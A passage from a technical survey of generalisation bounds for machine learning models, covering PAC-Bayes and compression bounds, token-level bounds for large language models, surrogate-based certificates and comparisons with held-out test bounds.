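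It is zero if the two are equal and large if Q favours functions that have little probability under P.

Write Z(f) = R(f) − R̂(f) for the deviation of f. Jensen's inequality for the logarithm, which is concave, gives for any λ > 0

λ E_Q Z(f) − KL(Q‖P) = E_Q ln( exp(λZ(f)) P(f)/Q(f) ) ≤ ln E_Q[ exp(λZ(f)) P(f)/Q(f) ] ≤ ln E_P exp(λZ(f)).

In the last step, the factor P(f)/Q(f) turns an average under Q into an average under P. Rearranging,

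E_Q Z(f) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P exp(λZ(f)) ) / λ.

The posterior now appears on the right only through the KL divergence. Since P does not depend on the sample, we can average exp(λZ(f)) over samples for one function at a time, and Hoeffding's lemma bounds each average by exp(λ²/(8n)). By Markov's inequality, E_P exp(λZ(f)) is therefore at most exp(λ²/(8n))/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. In that case, every posterior satisfies

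E_Q R(f) ≤ E_Q R̂(f) + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ + λ/(8n).

The best λ depends on the KL divergence, which we know only after training, whereas λ must be fixed beforehand. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, state the usual form, due to McAllester and Maurer, which avoids this problem:

E_Q R(f) ≤ E_Q R̂(f) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the confidence term in the numerator rises from 4.6 to 9.9.

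If P is uniform over N functions and Q has all its probability on one of them, the KL divergence is ln N, as in the bound for a finite set. If Q is uniform over k of the N functions, the divergence is ln(N/k). With a million functions, spreading Q over a thousand of them halves the divergence from 13.8 to 6.9.

### File length as a measure of complexity

For a single function f from a countable class, the KL divergence is ln(1/P(f)). The union bound also gives this case directly, with a share P(f)δ of the failure probability for each function:

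R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Any way of storing functions as computer files defines a suitable prior. Let C(f) be the length in bits of the file for f. If no file is the beginning of another, the numbers 2^(−C(f)) add up to at most 1, by Kraft's inequality. We can then use them as prior probabilities P(f), so ln(1/P(f)) = C(f) ln 2. Ordinary files do not satisfy the condition, but putting each file's length before its contents fixes this and adds about 2 ln C(f) to ln(1/P(f)).

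The network with 11,301 parameters from the earlier sections shows how the penalty depends on file length, for n = 60,000 and δ = 0.01:

| File for the trained network | Size | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits per weight | 45 kB | 1.45 |
| 8 bits per weight | 11 kB | 0.72 |
| Compressed further | 1 kB | 0.22 |
| Compressed further | 100 bytes | 0.07 |

If the network still fits in 1 kB with a training error of 3%, its error on new data is at most 25%. The user must choose the file format before seeing the data, but can try any number of training and compression methods afterwards, because the bound holds for all files at once. The architecture and a random seed can be part of the format, so random initial weights take up no space in the file.

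A network that memorises random labels cannot have a short file. There are 10^50,000 ways to label 50,000 images with ten categories, and files of C bits can specify only 2^C of them, so almost all labellings need a file of about 166,000 bits, which gives a penalty of 1.07. A network with the same architecture that fits the true labels may have a much shorter file. The two-sided objection still applies. If a trained classifier fails on another, equally likely sample, as in Nagarajan and Kolter's examples, its file must be too long for a useful bound.

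### Noisy weights and balls around a network

Instead of rounding weights, we can add noise to them. Let P be a Gaussian distribution centred at the initial weights w₀, and Q a Gaussian centred at the trained weights w, both with standard deviation s in every coordinate. Then

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2s²).

If training moves the weights a distance of 10 and s is 0.1, the divergence is 5,000 and the penalty for 60,000 examples is 0.20. With s = 0.01, the penalty is 2.0. The bound is useful only if the network still classifies the training data well when large noise is added to its weights, so it works better for networks that are not sharp. The PAC-Bayes measure in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues uses this idea.

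In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used Gaussian distributions over weights to compute non-vacuous bounds for neural networks with many more parameters than training examples. Their guarantee covers a network with freshly drawn random weights, not the original trained network. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, trace the use of Gaussians to Hinton and van Camp in 1993 and note that Gaussians make the KL divergence easy to compute but ignore much of the geometry of nonlinear networks.

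They return to the single trained function f by a different choice of posterior. Take all functions within distance ε of f, and let Q be the prior restricted to this ball. Its KL divergence from P is ln(1/P(ball)). If every function in the ball has nearly the same generalisation gap as f, the gap of f is at most about

ε + √( ln(1/P(ball)) / n ),

up to constants and a confidence term. A single function may have zero prior probability, while a ball around it does not, so the method also works for real-valued weights.

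Covering numbers are the worst case of this bound. If P is uniform over an ε-net with N members, every ball of radius ε contains at least one member and so has probability at least 1/N, which makes the penalty at most the metric entropy ln N. Li and Xu show that the best prior for the hardest function in the class gives the covering number up to constants. Balls around other functions may have much higher probability, which makes the penalty smaller. They also prove a version that sums contributions from balls of different sizes, as chaining does with nets.

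For fully connected networks, their bound is roughly

√( (1/n) Σₗ (dₗ + dₗ₋₁) rₗ₋₁ ),

where dₗ is the width of layer l and rₗ₋₁ is the effective dimension of the values entering it, which counts the directions in which these values vary appreciably across the sample. With ten layers of width 1,000 and an effective dimension of 20 throughout, the expression is below 1 for more than 400,000 examples. At full dimension, it would take 20 million. Li and Xu report that the measure decreased as they made networks larger.

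The guarantee covers the trained network itself and needs no held-out data, but it contains unspecified constants and depends partly on the unknown data distribution. A second theorem uses only the training sample, but it assumes that the main directions in the sample match those in the population closely enough. Li and Xu leave open when this holds. For now, the theory describes how the gap may scale but does not give a certified value for it.

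### The first bounds for language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A model that gives equal probability to all V tokens in its vocabulary has a loss of log₂ V bits, which is 15.62 bits with GPT-2's vocabulary.

This loss has no upper limit, because the model may give the actual token a probability close to zero. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, therefore mix the model's probabilities with uniform ones:

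(1 − α) · (model's probability) + α/V.

For α = 0.1, the loss then has a range of at most 18.8 bits, and the mixing raises the loss on any token by at most 0.15 bits. The penalty in the bound is proportional to the range of the loss. A larger α shrinks the range, and therefore the penalty, but makes the predictions worse.

Tokens within a document depend on each other, so the examples here are whole documents, and the loss of a document is its average loss per token. This reduces n so much that the model's file has to be very short. Lotfi and colleagues combine two restrictions on training. The change to each weight matrix is a product of two thin matrices (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA). The entries of these thin matrices depend on a much shorter vector through a fixed random projection. Training adjusts only this vector, and the file stores its rounded values.

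For GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, the bound is 12.12 bits per token. Without the two restrictions it is 70.76 bits, which is vacuous. The compressed model has a validation loss of 10.53 bits, fairly close to the bound, but the same architecture trained normally reaches 4.35 bits. The normal model gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 1 in 20, compared with about 1 in 1,500 for the compressed model. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that the compressed model often writes ungrammatical text.

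They also report that larger models have better bounds, but the evidence is thin. Across five models with 124 to 849 million parameters, the bound varied only between 11.95 and 12.12 bits, and the bound on the error rate for the most likely token showed no clear trend.

### Treating each token as an example

A training set has far more tokens than documents. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) uses the tokens as data points by bounding a different quantity. This is the model's expected loss when the next token is redrawn from the true distribution, averaged over all contexts in the training text, which are held fixed.

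The proof no longer needs independent examples. Given the text so far, the difference between the expected and actual loss on the next token has mean zero. Hoeffding's lemma therefore bounds the difference's conditional exponential moment, whatever the preceding text. Applying the lemma to the last token, then to the one before it, and so on gives the same product of bounds as for independent examples. Differences that have mean zero given the past are called martingale differences, and the resulting inequality is Azuma's inequality.

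With 1.2 trillion tokens, the file can be as large as a whole model stored at 2 bits per weight. The bounds for models compressed in this way after normal training are:

| Model | Bound (bits per token) | Bound on error of most likely token |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 47.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.51 | 47.85% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.39 | 58.26% |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

The larger models have weaker guarantees because their files are longer. If the loss has a range of 18 bits, the penalty is about 1.1 bits for a model with seven billion parameters and 3.6 bits for one with seventy billion. Unlike the first compressed GPT-2, these models write good text.

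To check that the bounds reflect more than word frequencies, Lotfi and colleagues also computed them for Markov chains, which use a table to predict the next token from the last few. The best Markov chain had a bound of 10.5 bits, compared with 7.6 for GPT-2 small on the same data. With four tokens of context, the table became so large that the bound rose to 22.4 bits.

The guarantee does not cover new contexts, and a user's questions are usually new. Lotfi and colleagues respond that many contexts allow a wide range of next tokens, so repeating the training text is not enough for a low loss. They approximated the quantity in the bound for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found that it had correlations of 98 to 99% with published results on other tasks. Correlations this high are easy to obtain with so few models, all from one family. The guarantee fits better in antibody design, where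 biologists start from known sequences and change individual amino acids. A model with 94 million parameters has a bound of 1.62 bits in that setting, compared with 4.86 for random guessing.

### Scaling with compute

Developers usually train larger models on more text. For a fixed amount of training compute, the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) examines how the token-level bound changes as model and dataset grow together at this ratio.

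Let c = (D/n) b ln 2 be the length of the file per training token, where D is the number of parameters, n the number of tokens and b the number of bits per weight. Apart from a small confidence term in c, the loss of the rounded and smoothed model, in natural logarithms (nats, each 1.44 bits), is at most

R̂ + c ln V + Σ√c + √(2c) + (increase in training loss from rounding).

Here Σ measures how much the loss varies around its expected value under the model. Smoothing adds the term √(2c). Azuma's inequality would give a main term of about √(c/2) · ln V. Taking the variance into account replaces the square root of the complexity with the complexity itself, as with the squared loss in regression.

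Finzi and colleagues give a typical example with b = 3 and a vocabulary of 50,000. Then c is about 1/9, and the four terms after the training loss are 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 1.8 nats. With a training loss of 2 nats, the guarantee is about 3.8, compared with 11 for random guessing. Azuma's inequality would give a main term of about 2.6.

They evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, a family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and public training data, with weights rounded to 4 bits. Rounding broke the largest model, so they left it out. For the others, the variation Σ and the loss from rounding fell as the models grew. But at 20 tokens per parameter, c is the same for every model size, so the two largest terms still total about 2 nats. The improvement with scale comes from the smaller terms and the training loss.

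The file might need fewer bits per weight in larger models. Finzi and colleagues estimate this from the training curve. They consider a sender and a receiver who start with identical untrained models. The sender transmits each token using a code based on the current model, and both then train their models on it. At the end, the receiver has the whole text and the trained model. Subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the text with the final model from the length of the message gives an estimate of the information in the model. This difference equals the area between the training curve and the final loss.

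This estimate grows roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, so c would shrink with scale. At the sizes tested, the estimate is larger than the file at 4 bits per weight, and the two should be equal at 20 to 30 billion parameters. However, the estimate assumes that no shorter encoding of the text exists given the final model, which Finzi and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove. The bounds at a fixed number of bits do not need this assumption.

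### Certifying only what training changed

If the base model is fixed before the new data arrive, the file needs to contain only the changes to that model, so it is easier to keep short. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies this idea to a method that trains models on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, such as mathematics problems and programming problems with tests.

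A language model's answers are random, so even its average reward on the training prompts is hard to compute. Zhu and colleagues use a standard trick. They add suitable independent noise to every token's score and choose the token with the highest total, which gives the same distribution as ordinary sampling. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt and the noise. Since the noise does not depend on the model, the usual argument applies to pairs of prompts and noise.

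They first train a teacher, a version of Qwen3.5-4B with a large adapter, and then train a student to imitate it. In the student, only 16 numbers control the change to a weight matrix, and each is rounded to one of five levels. The bound does not depend on how the student was found, so the teacher's size does not affect it. Training the student's small adapter directly by reinforcement learning gave bounds 15% worse on average.

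In four domains, the accuracy guaranteed with 95% confidence was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. The guarantee uses no held-out prompts. It does not cover the teacher, though the student kept 84 to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. Some of the gain over the base model may come from learning the required answer format, since the checkers reject correct answers in the wrong format. The base model's training data may also have included some of the public problems, which would violate the assumption that the prior is independent of the data.

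Prompt optimisation changes a model's instructions but not its weights. The prior can then be the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's text. Akinwande and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 and obtained bounds within a few percentage points of the test error for image classification with large datasets. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) test it on hate speech detection with Gemini 2.0 Flash, using at most 160 labelled examples.

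The prior becomes more useful if the language model is first given a description of the task. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" then has a KL term of only 17.4. The bound on its error rate is 46.8% with 90% confidence, just below the 50% of a coin toss, and its test error is 11.2%. A longer prompt, optimised for training accuracy alone, has a KL term of 83.3 and a vacuous bound of 163%. Its training error is lower, at 8.7%, but its test error is higher, at 14.1%.

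The guarantee covers the unmodified model with the chosen prompt and needs no held-out data. However, the theorem assumes a sample size that does not depend on the results, which is doubtful here because the search tests promising prompts on more examples.

### Guarantees for the original model through a substitute

Bazinet and colleagues certify an unmodified network f by comparing it with a simpler surrogate h. Whenever f makes an error, either h makes one too or the two disagree. Hence

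R(f) ≤ R(h) + P(f and h disagree).

A compression or PAC-Bayes bound controls the first term. The second term does not depend on the true labels, so we can estimate it from unlabelled examples that were not used to train either network.

The table gives the guaranteed error rates at 99% confidence for a small convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
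|---|---|---|
| Norm-based bound | 3.1 × 10⁸ % | 3.8 × 10²¹ % |
| Surrogate with a short file | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Surrogate with random weights (PAC-Bayes) | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Measured test error of the original network | 0.50% | 5.84% |

A weak surrogate h loosens the bound because any image that h gets wrong and f gets right adds to both terms. The CIFAR-10 surrogate with a short file has a test error of about 15%, and its bound for f is more than twice that.

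The short file is also less impressive than it seems, because it contains only changes to an already trained network. Before compression, Bazinet and colleagues trained this surrogate on half of the training set, then computed its bound on the other half. The later changes take up about 30 bytes and barely improve the network, so the guarantee comes mostly from testing a trained network on new data. The surrogate trained on a random subset, which gives the best results in the table, uses an ordinary test-set bound on the remaining examples.

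Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, replace the signals at one layer of a model with a reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the signals as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. They restrict the reconstruction to a pool of features and count the possible pools. To get a bound for the original model, they then add the average change in loss caused by the reconstruction. The method leaves the weights unchanged but requires smoothing the predictions.

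On 70,000 held-out sequences, the bound is 14.84 bits for GPT-2 small and 13.60 bits for Gemma-2B, compared with 15.62 and 17.97 for random guessing. The pool for GPT-2 contains 24,399 of the 24,576 features, so it is hardly sparse, and the paper's formula overstates the number of pools of this size. The formula puts the logarithm of that number at about 24,600, whereas counting the ways to leave out 177 features gives about 1,050. With the exact count, the GPT-2 bound would fall to about 9.3 bits.

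### Comparison with a held-out test

Hoeffding's inequality needs no prior, file or cover if the model is fixed before anyone looks at the test data. With m test examples and losses between 0 and 1, the penalty is √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)). The table compares several of the bounds above with the held-out bounds this inequality would give, using the measured losses and the same confidence levels. The first row uses 95% confidence, and its held-out figure assumes α = 0.1.

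| Model | Published bound | Held-out examples | Held-out bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, whole documents | 12.12 bits, compressed model | 10,000 documents | about 4.7 bits, original model |
| Qwen3.5-4B with reward training | 6 to 11 points below student's accuracy | 4,096 prompts | 1.9 points below accuracy, student or teacher |
| Gemini with a chosen prompt | 46.8% error | 160 comments | about 20% error |
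| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 17.36% error | 9,000 labelled images | about 7.4% error |
| GPT-2 small with sparse features | 14.84 bits | 70,000 sequences | about 7.7 bits |

In every row, the held-out bound is tighter and applies to the original model, apart from any smoothing. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede this for their own method. The test examples must stay out of training, which matters with 160 labelled comments but is negligible with billions of tokens. Reusing a test set also does limited harm. By the finite-set bound, choosing the best of a million models on 10,000 examples only doubles the penalty at 99% confidence.

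A bound computed from training data is more useful than a test score during the search for a model, because it holds for every file or prompt at once and a training procedure can therefore minimise it directly, as Madras and colleagues do. Unlike a test score, it also identifies a property sufficient for generalisation, such as a short description. But, as with the compressed image classifiers that Zhang and Louis examined, a short file for an altered GPT-2 does not explain why the normally trained one generalises. The token-level bounds come closer to an explanation because models stored at 2 bits per weight still work well, though these bounds do not cover new contexts.
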